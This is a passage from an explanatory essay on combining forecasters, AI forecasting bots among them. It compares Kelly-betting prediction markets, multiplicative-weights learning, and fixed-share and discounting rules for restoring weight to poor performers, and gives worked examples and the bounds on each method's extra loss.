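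The benchmark, however, is a single trader, and the equal-weight average of the traders is often better than any of them. In the example, the average's total log loss is 1.136, lower than the market's 1.273. An operator can limit this gap by entering the average as another trader. If the average starts with half of the money, the market's total log loss can exceed the average's by at most ln 2 = 0.693, however long the market runs. In the example, this lowers the market's total log loss to 1.202.

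The guarantee also covers only log loss. Beygelzimer and colleagues leave open whether some other market design would give the same guarantee for the Brier score. A trader who gives probability 0 to something that happens loses all its money, so its later forecasts get no weight, however good they are.

### Staking only part of the Kelly amount

Many bettors stake a fixed fraction λ of what the Kelly rule recommends, usually because full Kelly betting makes wealth swing wildly. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this *fractional Kelly* betting is identical to full Kelly betting with a revised belief:

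p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m

A half-Kelly trader bets as though its probability were halfway between its own estimate and the market price. Deferring to the crowd in this way is often sensible. For example, in the online contest ProbabilitySports, the unweighted average of the forecasts outperformed 99.7% of the participants.

If every trader bets the same fraction λ of the full Kelly amount, the price m is still the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities, but money changes hands more slowly. If the event happens, the wealth of a trader who gave it probability p is multiplied by 1 − λ + λp/m, so the trader's share of total wealth moves only a fraction λ of the way to where full Kelly betting would have taken it.

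| | Forecast on question 2 | Mean Brier score | Mean log loss | Weights afterwards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.568 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Half Kelly | 0.470 | 0.204 | 0.601 | 0.315, 0.366, 0.320 |
| Full Kelly | 0.506 | 0.222 | 0.636 | 0.286, 0.429, 0.286 |

Betting only a fraction λ of the full Kelly amount slows learning and weakens the guarantee. Repeating the proof with λ below 1 gives a bound of ln(1/wᵢ)/λ, so half Kelly doubles it. In simulations with λ = 0.2, wealth stayed much more evenly distributed than under full Kelly, and the price behaved like an average of past outcomes in which each round counted 4% less than the one after it. This weighting makes the price fluctuate more when the true probability is constant, as it was in the simulations, but would presumably help when the true probability drifts.

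### Does the money end up with the best forecasters?

Economists call the idea that markets weight traders by past success the *market selection hypothesis*, and they have worked out when it holds. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) starts from a market of traders with logarithmic utility, which makes them Kelly bettors. If one trader's probability is exactly right, its share of the wealth tends to 1 and the price tends to the true probability. If no trader is exactly right, the wealth goes to the one whose belief is closest to the truth, measured by expected excess log loss, and the price settles on that trader's belief.

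Suppose an event happens half the time, and two traders always give it probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7. The first is closer, so the price in a full-Kelly market ends up near 0.4, though the plain average, 0.55, would have stayed closer to the truth. Massari's *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general criticism that by selecting the most accurate trader, the market loses any accuracy it could have gained from opposite biases cancelling out. The market can also put too much weight on the better of two forecasters with nearly equal skill. For the earlier pair with error standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.41, the best weight on the stronger one was 0.62. If the stronger one also has the lower log loss, a Kelly market will eventually give it a weight close to 1.

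Fractional betting can prevent this. When the price is near 0.4, the trader who believes 0.7 multiplies its wealth by 1.75 after a yes and by 0.5 after a no. One of each leaves it with 0.875 of what it had, so its wealth dwindles. With λ = 0.2, the factors are 1.15 and 0.9, their product is 1.035, and its wealth grows again. Both traders survive, and the price stays near 0.49. Kets, Pennock and colleagues study a whole class of such rules in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* and find that traders with different beliefs can coexist indefinitely if each risks only a little of its wealth at a time.

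A market can also favor a less accurate trader who is more patient. When traders spend part of their wealth, their survival depends on the logarithm of their discount factor (the weight they give to next period's consumption) minus the distance of their beliefs from the truth. A trader who believes 0.7 and has a discount factor of 0.99 would outlast a more accurate trader who believes 0.4 and has a factor of 0.92. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, shows that accurate traders prosper when everyone is equally patient and chooses how much to save. A pool of bots that cannot withdraw money automatically meets the condition of equal patience.

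Two other conditions are harder to meet. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves its selection results for complete markets, in which traders can bet on every contingency, and shows that selection can fail in incomplete ones. The results also assume a fixed set of traders over an unlimited time. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) finds that markets do not favour accurate beliefs when new agents keep entering and the process they are learning about keeps changing. Both are true of AI forecasters, which developers replace every few months.

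Selection can be very strict when these conditions hold. According to *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025), a trader survives only if its total log loss stays within a constant of every rival's. This follows from the formula for shares, because the ratio of two traders' wealth depends only on the difference between their losses. A trader loses its whole share even if it learns the right probabilities only slightly too slowly, so that its excess loss over a rival keeps growing like the logarithm of time. Its forecasts may be almost perfect by then, so its lost weight is a poor guide to how useful it would be in a pool.

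### What wealth measures besides accuracy

In a real market, the richest trader at the start may simply be the one who deposited the most. *Why prediction markets work* (Siemroth, 2014) argues that people with more to invest have a stronger incentive to find out what will happen, so they tend to forecast better and their extra weight improves the price. This may be true of people, but it seems less relevant to bots with identical search budgets. The operator of an AI pool can avoid the problem by giving every bot the same starting wealth. If the starting shares are unequal, the guarantee still limits their influence. A trader who starts with 0.1% of the money can beat the market by at most ln 1000 = 6.9 nats in total.

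Appetite for risk is a bigger difficulty, because the wealth-weighted price depends on Kelly betting. Traders with constant absolute risk aversion place bets whose size doesn't depend on their wealth. Each buys a number of contracts proportional to the gap between its log-odds and the price's. Purchases and sales must balance, so the price is a log-odds pool weighted by each trader's tolerance for risk. Winning money doesn't increase a trader's weight in this market, so the market doesn't weight traders by past success. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that when Kelly traders bet against other kinds of traders, a Kelly trader can accumulate wealth despite a worse forecasting record than its rivals, because the others size their bets badly.

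Timing also affects a trader's profit. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, a 2026 study by Joshua Della Vedova found that more accurate traders were not more profitable. They usually traded after the price already reflected the information behind their forecasts. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites that study among several in which a small group of sophisticated traders takes most of the gains, which come from ordinary customers.

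A forecaster who agrees with the market price is as accurate as the price but earns nothing by trading. That is not necessarily a fault if the goal is to weight forecasters in a pool, because this forecaster adds nothing to the price. Brier scores can fail to distinguish such a forecaster from one who improves on the price. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an argument by Sethi and colleagues that an average of daily Brier scores can reward a model whose forecast drifts predictably toward the eventual outcome. A trading test would not reward the model in the same way, because other traders can profit from a predictable drift. But fees and limits on bet size also affect trading profits, so a forecaster may fail to make money only because of the exchange's rules.

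Finally, the price can respond too little to news when traders have different beliefs and limited wealth, as *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) notes. Suppose two equally rich traders give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and then news arrives that doubles its odds. Their probabilities rise to 0.33 and 0.89. If they trade only after the news, the price is 0.61, whereas applying the same news to their original average of 0.5 would give 0.67.

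### Market makers, order books and accurate losers

A Kelly market needs buyers and sellers to turn up together, which is a problem if only a few bots are trading. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, solved it with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone. His best-known version is the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, develops further. If the program has sold x contracts on "yes" and y on "no", its price for "yes" is

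e^(x/b) / (e^(x/b) + e^(y/b))

where b sets how much money it takes to move the price. A trader who moves the price from q to p makes a profit of b ln(p/q) if the event happens and b ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. That is b times the improvement in log loss. With b = $100, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8 earns $47.00 after a yes and loses $91.63 after a no. If the price starts at 0.5, the operator can lose at most b ln 2, or $69.31, no matter how many people trade.

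This ties profit directly to accuracy, but it also changes how the market combines forecasts. A trader with enough money maximises its expected profit by moving the price to its own probability, so the final price may be the last trader's opinion rather than an average. Wealth limits a trader's influence only when the trader can't afford to move the price that far.

The largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, instead use order books, which match one trader's offer with another's. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the link between accuracy and profit then depends on how a trader sizes its bets. In one example, three possible outcomes have true probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The market prices them at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the forecaster gives 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market,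 yet under the Kelly rule it gets back an average of 72 cents on the dollar. But its expected log loss is worse than the market's, at 2.73 against 2.09. In a market without fees or spreads, a Kelly trader whose expected log loss is lower than the market's always has a positive expected profit.

For traders who care about the Brier score, Gu and colleagues derive a different stake, proportional to p − m. On a yes/no question with outcome o, buying 2(p − m) contracts gives a profit of

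2(p − m)(o − m) = [(o − m)² − (o − p)²] + (p − m)²

before trading costs. The bracket is the amount by which the forecaster beats the price on the Brier score. The last term rewards disagreement with the price whether or not the forecaster is more accurate, so an inaccurate forecaster can make money. If the price is 0.5, the truth is 0.6 and the forecast is 0.9, the bracket averages −0.08 and the last term is 0.16, for an expected profit of 0.08.

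Gu and colleagues tested these stakes on 94,453 forecasts of Kalshi and Polymarket events by 18 combinations of AI model and prompt. Five of the 18 beat the market's Brier score by a statistically reliable margin, and they earned simulated returns of 26% to 39% with the new stakes. The models ranked differently by profit than by accuracy. One version of GPT-5.5 earned about 17% although it was less accurate than the prices it traded against, and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol under stakes based on log loss despite a smaller accuracy advantage.

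Kelly betting wiped out many of the models in the same simulations, but this is weaker evidence against the Kelly rule than it seems, because the formula in the paper's appendix is wrong for bets against an event. It divides by 1 − m, where m is the market price, instead of by m. At a price of 0.95 and a forecast of 0.5, the formula would stake nine times the trader's wealth, using borrowed money, while the Kelly rule would stake 47%.

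The paper's live trial shows how much a short trading record can depend on luck. An agent running on Gemini 3 turned $200 into $360.67 on Kalshi in 26 days, a return of 80%, but the return was 24% without its three best and three worst trades. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) also found, in a preliminary test that kept the forecaster fixed, that the choice of bets, their size and the risk limits materially changed the results.

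An operator who already has every bot's probabilities can avoid most of these problems by not running an exchange. It can collect all the forecasts at the same moment, credit each bot with an imaginary $100, and after each question multiply each balance by p/m if the event happened or (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it didn't. Fees, timing and staking skill then no longer matter, and the weights depend only on log loss. The drawback is that the bots never see a price, so they can't learn from one another or look for what the others have missed.

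## What does multiplicative-weights learning guarantee?

An operator who keeps an imaginary balance for each bot is already using multiplicative weights, but the rule also works with losses other than log loss. If Lᵢ is forecaster i's total loss on all the questions so far and η is the learning rate, its weight on the next question is

**wᵢ = e^(−ηLᵢ) / (e^(−ηL₁) + … + e^(−ηL_N))**

Each of the N forecasters starts with a weight of 1/N. Under log loss with a learning rate of 1, the weights equal the forecasters' shares of wealth in a Kelly market where everyone starts with equal money. Under the Brier score, A, B and C have total losses of 0.53, 0.32 and 0.53 after their two questions. A learning rate of 2 gives them weights of 0.284, 0.432 and 0.284, and a learning rate of ½ gives 0.321, 0.357 and 0.321.

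The rule comes from computer science. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) studies a master program that makes yes/no predictions from the predictions of N other programs. An older method follows the majority and drops every program that was wrong. If one program is perfect, each mistake by the master removes at least half of the remaining programs, so a pool of 100 leads to at most six mistakes. If no program is perfect, the method eventually drops them all. Littlestone and Warmuth instead multiplied the weight of each wrong program by a fixed fraction. They proved that the master's mistakes never exceed a constant times (ln N + m), where m is the number of mistakes the best program makes.

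Vovk (1995), in *A Game of Prediction with Expert Advice*, studied which loss functions let a pool keep its total loss within a fixed amount of its best member's, however many forecasts it makes. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended multiplicative-weights learning to any loss between 0 and 1 and called the algorithm Hedge. Their example is a gambler who divides his stake among friends who bet on horses, hoping to do nearly as well as if he had given it all to the luckiest friend.

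### What the learning rate does

A learning rate of 0 keeps the weights equal, while a very high one puts all the weight on the forecaster with the best record so far, a strategy called follow the leader. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) gives an example where this strategy does badly. Two forecasters have losses of ½ and 0 on the first question, 0 and 1 on the second, and 1 and 0 on the third, with the last two pairs alternating from then on. After the first question, follow the leader always picks the forecaster who is about to lose 1, while each forecaster loses only about ½ per question on average.

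Multiplicative weights avoids this by adding a penalty for concentration. Its weights are the ones that minimise

w₁L₁ + … + w_N L_N − H(w)/η

where H(w) is the entropy of the weights, which is largest when they are equal. Shrinkage toward equal weights does something similar, but it moves toward an estimated best mixture and stops there. Under multiplicative weights with a fixed η, the losses keep growing while the penalty stays the same size, so even a small lasting difference in skill eventually gives one forecaster nearly all the weight.

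Chen and Vaughan's main result concerns automated market makers. Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule sets prices by the multiplicative-weights formula with η = 1/b, where b sets how much money it takes to move the price. The number of contracts sold on an outcome replaces the negative of its total loss. Chen and Vaughan also prove that every market maker with a convex cost function matches a learning rule that minimises past loss plus some penalty. These markets use trades to learn weights for outcomes, but they don't weight traders by their track records.

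*Interpreting prediction markets*, by Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid, analyzes a market in which Kelly bettors trade with a market maker one at a time. The price follows a standard learning algorithm whose learning rate is again the inverse of b. When b is small, the latest price can be far from the traders' average belief, and the average of all prices to date is a much better estimate of that belief.

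### The guarantees and their proof

In a Kelly market where N forecasters start with equal money, the market's total log loss is at most ln N nats higher than the best forecaster's. With 100 forecasters and 300 questions, that limit is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, or about 0.015 per question.

A similar proof covers other losses. Let S be the average of e^(−ηLᵢ) over all N forecasters. It starts at 1, and each question multiplies it by the weighted average of e^(−ηℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is forecaster i's loss on that question. Suppose that the pool's own loss ℓ on each question satisfies e^(−ηℓ) ≥ Σ wᵢe^(−ηℓᵢ). Then e^(−ηL) is at least S after T questions, where L is the pool's total loss. But S is an average of N positive numbers, so it is at least e^(−ηLᵢ)/N for every i. Taking logarithms gives

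**L ≤ Lᵢ + (ln N)/η**

Under log loss with η = 1, e^(−ℓᵢ) is the probability that forecaster i gave to what happened, so the linear pool passes this test with equality and S = e^(−L). *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) proves the log-loss case in three lines. With the Brier score, the linear pool always passes this test only when η is at most ½, so its bound is 2 ln N. Vovk and Zhdanov (2009), in *Prediction With Expert Advice For The Brier Game*, show that a different pooling rule passes it up to η = 2 and achieves ½ ln N, which no method can improve on. (They add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so their own figures are twice as large.) For a yes/no question their rule is

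p = ½ + (G₀ − G₁)/2

where G₁ = −½ ln Σ wᵢe^(−2(1 − pᵢ)²) and G₀ = −½ ln Σ wᵢe^(−2pᵢ²). These are the most that the pool may lose after a yes and after a no. On question 1, where A, B and C gave 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the limits are 0.197 and 0.314. The plain average, 0.567, would break the second limit, since 0.567² = 0.321. The special rule gives 0.559 and meets both.

If the loss is only known to lie between 0 and 1, each question adds at most η/8 to the bound on how far the weighted average of the members' losses can exceed the best member's loss. For N members and T questions, the total bound is (ln N)/η + ηT/8, which is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). If the loss is also convex, as the Brier score is, the linear pool's loss is no larger than that weighted average.

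| Loss | Learning rate | Pooling rule | Bound on regret | Per question, N = 100, T = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1 | Linear pool | ln N | 0.015 |
| Brier score | 2 | Vovk and Zhdanov's | ½ ln N | 0.008 |
| Brier score | ½ | Linear pool | 2 ln N | 0.031 |
| Any convex loss from 0 to 1 | 0.35 | Linear pool | √(T ln N / 2) | 0.088 |

All of these bounds hold even if an adversary picks the outcomes, but some are loose. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters and the best AI systems differed by 0.017 in adjusted Brier score, less than the 0.031 that the linear pool might lose while learning the weights.

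### Losing the benefit of averaging

All four bounds compare the pool with its best single member, but an equal-weight average can beat every member. Under log loss with η = 1, multiplicative weights can't beat the best member over a whole series of questions. Its total loss is −ln S, where S is an average of the terms e^(−Lᵢ) and so cannot exceed the largest of them. The pool's total loss therefore lies between the best member's total loss and that loss plus ln N.

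Suppose two forecasters assign every event a probability of either 70% or 30%. Each favors the correct outcome on 70% of questions, independently of the other. Each has an expected log loss of 0.611 per question. Their equal-weight average is 50% whenever they disagree, and its expected loss is 0.574.

Each time the two forecasters disagree, multiplicative weights with η = 1 shifts the ratio of their weights by a factor of 7/3 in favour of the one that was right. They disagree on 42% of questions and each is right half of those times, so the ratio drifts at random, and nothing pulls it back toward 1. After 100 questions, there is about a 59% chance that luck alone has given one of them more than 20 times the weight of the other. At a ratio of 30 to 1, the pool has lost about 86% of the benefit of averaging.

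| | Expected total log loss over 300 questions |
|---|---|
| Either forecaster alone | 183.3 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 1 | 180.1 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.1 | 173.2 |
| Equal weights | 172.3 |

The pool with η = 1 meets the guarantee, since its total loss is within ln 2 = 0.69 nats of the luckier forecaster's. It still loses about 8 nats more than a pool that never updates its weights.

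Statisticians call this weighting *Bayesian model averaging*. Like a Kelly market, it settles on the single closest model even when every model is wrong. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025) point out in *Bayesian Ensembling* that the result can be arbitrarily worse than a good mixture of the models.

### Learning more slowly

With η = 0.1, the pool in the example recovers most of the benefit of averaging, as the table shows, but it takes ten times as long as at η = 1 to react to a forecaster who really is worse. If one forecaster loses 0.05 nats more per question than another, its relative weight halves in about 14 questions at η = 1 and about 139 at η = 0.1. The guarantee also weakens tenfold, from ln N to (ln N)/η, which is 46 nats for 100 forecasters, or 0.15 nats per question over 300 questions.

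A fixed low rate only postpones the problem, because the gap between the two total losses keeps growing by chance, roughly as √T. A rate that falls over time can offset this. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026) discusses a version with η = 2√(ln N / t) on question t, which keeps a worst-case bound proportional to √(T ln N) without requiring T to be known in advance. In the two-forecaster example, the falling rate cancels the growing gap, so the typical ratio of the weights stays near 2.5 to 1 however long the series runs. A forecaster who is really better still ends up with most of the weight, because a real difference in skill adds to the gap in proportion to t.

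### Competing with the best mixture

Another remedy is to change the benchmark from the best forecaster to the best fixed set of weights in hindsight. The idea comes from investing. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes two stocks that each double one day and halve the next, on opposite days. Neither stock gains anything over time, yet an investor who resets to half in each every morning gains 25% a day. Thomas Cover's *universal portfolio* of 1991 nearly matches the long-run growth rate of the best such fixed split. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) notes a similar result for the linear pool under log loss, with regret that grows only like the logarithm of T. In effect, Cover's method treats every possible mixture as a separate forecaster and runs a Kelly market among them.

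For two forecasters, the bound on extra loss is small. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a bound of ½ ln(π(T + 1)) for T questions, which is 3.4 nats for 300 questions. In the example above, that would keep the pool's total loss within 3.4 nats of the loss from equal weights or any better mixture. With many forecasters the bound is much larger, because there are so many mixtures to search. If the method starts by weighting every mixture equally, the bound for N forecasters is the logarithm of the binomial coefficient C(T + N − 1, N − 1). For 100 forecasters and 300 questions, this is 220 nats, or 0.73 a question, which is more than the 0.69 a question that anyone loses by always answering 0.5.

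Simpler rules get similar behaviour with less computation. Waxman and colleagues recommend one that multiplies each weight by e^(ηpᵢ/p̄), where pᵢ and p̄ are the probabilities that the forecaster and the pool gave to what happened. If forecaster 1 in the example has nearly all the weight, its ratio pᵢ/p̄ is about 1, while forecaster 2's averages 1.16, so forecaster 2 gains weight. The Kelly market responds to the logarithm of the ratio, which averages 0 for forecaster 2, so it leaves forecaster 2's weight where it is. The bounds for simple gradient rules of this kind grow like √T instead of ln T.

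Waxman and colleagues also test a rule called Soft-Bayes, which multiplies each weight by 1 − η + ηpᵢ/p̄. This is the same update as in a market where everyone bets a fraction η of the full Kelly amount.

A less demanding option is to enter the equal-weight average as an extra forecaster, as a market operator can. This protects against doing much worse than equal weights, but it doesn't search for anything better.

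### Late outcomes and skipped questions

The proofs assume that the operator learns each outcome before the next question. Ballarin and colleagues note that forecasts made further ahead need a separate analysis. *Aggregating Algorithm for Prediction of Packs* (2017) handles outcomes that arrive in batches by treating each batch as one outcome. For log loss and batches of K questions, dividing the learning rate by K preserves the proof and raises the bound to K ln N. With 100 forecasters, 300 questions and batches of ten, the bound is 0.15 nats a question, ten times what it is without batching. The increase may be much smaller in practice. Vovk and Zhdanov report that their results on football and tennis matches looked the same when they froze the weights during simultaneous matches.

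Late outcomes can also bias the weights. A question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" can usually resolve early only if the event happens. Forecasters who lean toward "yes" therefore collect credit years before the others can.

Skipped questions need their own rule, because a forecaster that answers nothing has a total loss of zero and would soon have the largest weight. *Sleeping Experts*, a set of lecture slides from Royal Holloway, University of London, gives the standard solution, which dates to 1997 work by Yoav Freund and colleagues. The pool combines only the forecasters that answered, and assigns its own loss to each forecaster that skipped the question.

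After question 1, the Kelly weights of A, B and C are 8/17, 6/17 and 3/17. If C had skipped question 2, the pool of A and B would have given (8 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.4)/14 = 0.571. The event did not happen, so A's weight would have fallen to 0.329, B's would have risen to 0.494, and C's would have stayed at 0.176. When forecasters can skip questions, the guarantee is that the pool's total loss on the questions a forecaster answered exceeds that forecaster's loss by at most ln N. A forecaster can still keep its weight from falling by skipping questions it finds hard.

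Another option is to fill in the missing forecasts. Van Eijk and Ghosh (2025), in *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses*, do this with a statistical model of financial analysts' revenue forecasts and report that their learned weights beat equal ones. They tuned those weights mainly to predict whether the result would fall above or below the consensus, so the finding may not carry over to Brier scores.

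### Tests against the simple average

Vovk and Zhdanov treated bookmakers' odds as forecasts and recorded how far each method ever fell behind the best bookmaker so far. For 10,087 tennis matches and four bookmakers, the results, converted to the Brier score used here, were:

| Method | Largest total shortfall | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Their pooling rule, η = 2 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Linear pool, η = 2 | 0.55 | none |
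| Linear pool, η = ½ | 1.22 | 2.77 |
| Follow the leader | 0.78 | none |
| Equal weights | 1.90 | none |
| Kelly weights (log loss, η = 1) | 2.33 | none |

Equal weights did worse than most of the learning rules, but their shortfall of 1.90 over the whole series is less than 0.0002 a match, too little for most users to care about. The Kelly weights did worst on tennis but best on 6,473 football matches, so the ranking of the rules depends a good deal on the data.

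Waxman and colleagues found that online learning of mixtures beat Bayesian model averaging in every case they tested, and often beat any fixed set of weights when conditions changed. In an earlier simulation in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), fitted mixtures also did better than Bayesian model averaging, except when samples were extremely small.

Ballarin and colleagues report the largest recent gains over simple averaging. They forecast quarterly US GDP growth for 48 quarters with pools of 1,000 echo state networks, which are neural networks with random internal connections and a trained output layer. AdaHedge, a version of multiplicative weights that lowers its learning rate only as much as past losses require, had a squared error 19% to 42% lower than the simple average in all 16 pools.

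The guarantee is too loose to explain this success. For 1,000 forecasters and 48 questions, the general bound allows an average loss 0.27 higher than the best forecaster's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights could exploit large differences in skill within the pools. Some pools contained many networks whose settings pushed their forecasts close to zero, and a simple average includes those too. Follow the leader often did better than AdaHedge, but it did worse than the simple average in two of the 16 pools.

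## What is gained and lost by giving weight back to poor performers?

A Kelly market gives a forecaster with a bad record almost no weight, and it is slow to restore that weight when conditions change in the forecaster's favour. Suppose a pool has two forecasters, Early and Late, who start with half of the money each. On each of the first 200 questions, Late's log loss is 0.1 nats higher than Early's, meaning that Late gives the actual outcome about 0.905 times the probability Early does. On the next 200 questions, the roles reverse. After question 200, Late has about two billionths of the money. It then regains its share as fast as it lost it, so the two draw level only at question 400, the end of Late's good spell.

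A benchmark that follows Early for 200 questions and then switches to Late has a total log loss 20 nats lower than the market's. Equal weighting does hardly better than the market, with a loss 19.5 nats higher than the benchmark's, because it always puts half the weight on the wrong forecaster. *Re-endowment*, which returns part of the weight or wealth to all forecasters, lies between the market and equal weighting, but in this example it can do far better than either.

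### The fixed-share rule

The standard form of re-endowment is the *fixed-share* rule, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998. After each question the operator updates the weights as usual, collects a fraction a of every forecaster's weight, and divides the proceeds equally among all N forecasters:

**new weight = (1 − a) × updated weight + a/N**

Koolen and de Rooij (2008) note in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* that, with log loss and a learning rate of 1, setting a = 0 gives the pure Kelly market and a = 1 gives equal weighting. Herbster and Warmuth's version divides each contribution among the other forecasters, which is equivalent to using a slightly different a. In the earlier example, the Kelly weights of A, B and C after question 1 were 0.471, 0.353 and 0.176. Sharing with a = 0.1 changes them to 0.457, 0.351 and 0.192.

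The rule's guarantee follows from the one for Kelly markets. Imagine a market with one trader for every possible *sequence* of forecasters, such as "Early for 200 questions, then Late". The operator spreads the starting money over these traders as if each sequence came from a lottery. The lottery picks the first forecaster at random. Before every later question it keeps the current forecaster with probability 1 − a, and otherwise draws again from all N, possibly picking the same one. The chance of moving to a particular other forecaster is therefore a/N, and the chance of staying is 1 − a + a/N. A sequence that switches k times in T questions starts with this share of the money:

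(1/N) × (a/N)^k × (1 − a + a/N)^(T − 1 − k)

The bound for Kelly markets is minus the logarithm of this share, so the extra loss against a benchmark that switches k times is at most

**ln N + k ln(N/a) − (T − 1 − k) ln(1 − a + a/N)**

With 400 questions and two forecasters there are 2^400 such traders, but the operator needs to track only two balances. All the traders who follow Late on the current question make the same forecast, so only their combined wealth matters, and the fixed-share rule computes it exactly. Mourtada and Maillard (2017) credit Vovk with this insight in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*. Their version for other losses divides the bound by the learning rate, so the bound doubles for a linear pool under the Brier score.

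### What sharing gains and what it costs

For Early and Late with a = 0.01, the three terms of the bound are 0.69, 5.30 and 1.99 nats, which total 7.99. The actual loss in the example is 4.8 nats.

| Share a | Late's weight after question 200 | Questions Late then needs to regain half the weight | Nats behind the switching benchmark | Cost per question while Early leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure market) | about 0 | 200 | 20.0 | about 0 |
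| 0.001 | 0.5% | 47 | 5.5 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 24 | 4.8 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 6 | 12.5 | 0.030 |
| 1 (equal weights) | 50% | 0 | 19.5 | 0.049 |

With a = 0.01, the operator gives Late only 0.5% weight per question, but Late's weight settles at 5% because it loses each addition gradually while new ones keep arriving. This accumulation is why Late recovers so quickly.

In stable times, sharing weight adds at most −ln(1 − a + a/N) to the log loss per question. With a = 0.01, that is 0.005 nats for two forecasters and 0.01 nats for a very large pool. This limit holds however bad the forecasters who receive the shared weight are, even if they give probability 0 to everything that happens.

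The benefit varies much more, because it depends on how far apart the forecasters are. If Early and Late differed by 0.02 nats per question instead of 0.1, the pure market would end only 4.0 nats behind the benchmark. Sharing 1% would cut that gap to about 2.6 nats, an improvement of less than 0.004 nats per question. The bound would still be 7.99 nats, which is worse than the pure market's 4.0.

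Large pools also weaken the rule, because the operator splits the same share of weight among more forecasters. Following a changing leader then adds a lot of loss unless the leader is much better than the rest. In a pool of 274 bots with a = 0.01, each bot receives less than 0.004% of the total weight per question. If one neglected bot became 0.1 nats better than all the others, it would need about 80 questions to reach half of the weight, and the bound for one switch in 400 questions rises to 19.8 nats. With 100 forecasters, 300 questions and three switches, the best choice of a still leaves a bound of 35 nats, or 0.12 per question.

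Choosing *a* is less of a problem. The value that minimizes the bound is roughly the fraction of questions on which the benchmark switches. For Early and Late this is 0.005, which lowers the bound only from 8.0 to 7.7. An operator who doesn't know how often the lead will change can also learn *a* from the data by running many values side by side, which is in effect another Kelly market. Under a bound reported by Koolen and de Rooij, this adds at most 4 nats of loss over 400 questions.

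Sharing also counters the Kelly market's drift toward one of two equally good forecasters. If one has 30 times the other's weight, one round of sharing with a = 0.01 reduces the ratio to 26 to 1. Koolen and de Rooij remark that mixing over many sequences of forecasters often predicts much better than any single sequence. But the bound compares the pool only with single sequences, so it doesn't measure how much of averaging's benefit the pool will keep.

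### Other ways to give weight back

An operator can instead set a minimum weight, raising any forecaster below it and scaling down the rest in proportion. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) proves that this has almost the same worst-case guarantee as fixed share, but the two can behave differently in practice. With a minimum of 0.5%, which equals a/N in the example, Late needs 53 questions to regain half of the weight, and the pool ends 6.1 nats behind the benchmark. However, the pool loses only 0.0005 nats per question in stable times. A 0.5% minimum thus helps poor performers much less than a share of a = 0.01, and it does nothing for a forecaster that has 10% of the weight but deserves 50%.

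*Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (Lu and Zhang, 2019) builds the minimum weight into the update. It sets the minimum at S/(TN), where S is the number of stretches with different leaders, T is the number of questions and N is the number of forecasters. For Early and Late, that would be 0.25%. The paper also combines the minimum with other learning rules to get tighter bounds when the leaders' losses are small, or when every forecaster's loss changes slowly from one question to the next.

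Discounting old results shrinks past losses instead of directly giving weight to poor performers. Before adding the latest loss, the operator multiplies each forecaster's total loss by a factor such as 0.98. A forecaster who is better by 0.1 nats per question can then build a total lead of at most 0.1/0.02 = 5 nats. Late has 0.7% of the weight after question 200 and needs 34 more questions to reach half. The pool ends about 4.9 nats behind the benchmark, close to the result for fixed share. Recovery would also take 34 questions if the forecasters differed by 0.02 nats or by 0.5, because the recovery time depends only on the discount factor.

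The example leaves out luck, though, and discounting does badly when luck affects scores. A factor of 0.98 gives the pool a memory of about 50 questions, far fewer than it takes to detect a small difference in skill, so the pool would keep shifting weight between similar forecasters because of luck. Lowering the learning rate reduces these shifts but also slows the response to real changes.

Another option is to let the share fall over time. Mourtada and Maillard analyse a = 1/t on question t, which requires no guess about how many questions or changes of leader there will be. Over the whole series, sharing adds at most ln T to the bound, so the average addition per question shrinks toward zero. For Early and Late, their bound is 12.7 nats instead of 8.0. The drawback is that the pool adapts more slowly the longer it runs, because a forecaster who has been poor for a thousand questions gets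 less weight back than one who has been poor for fifty.

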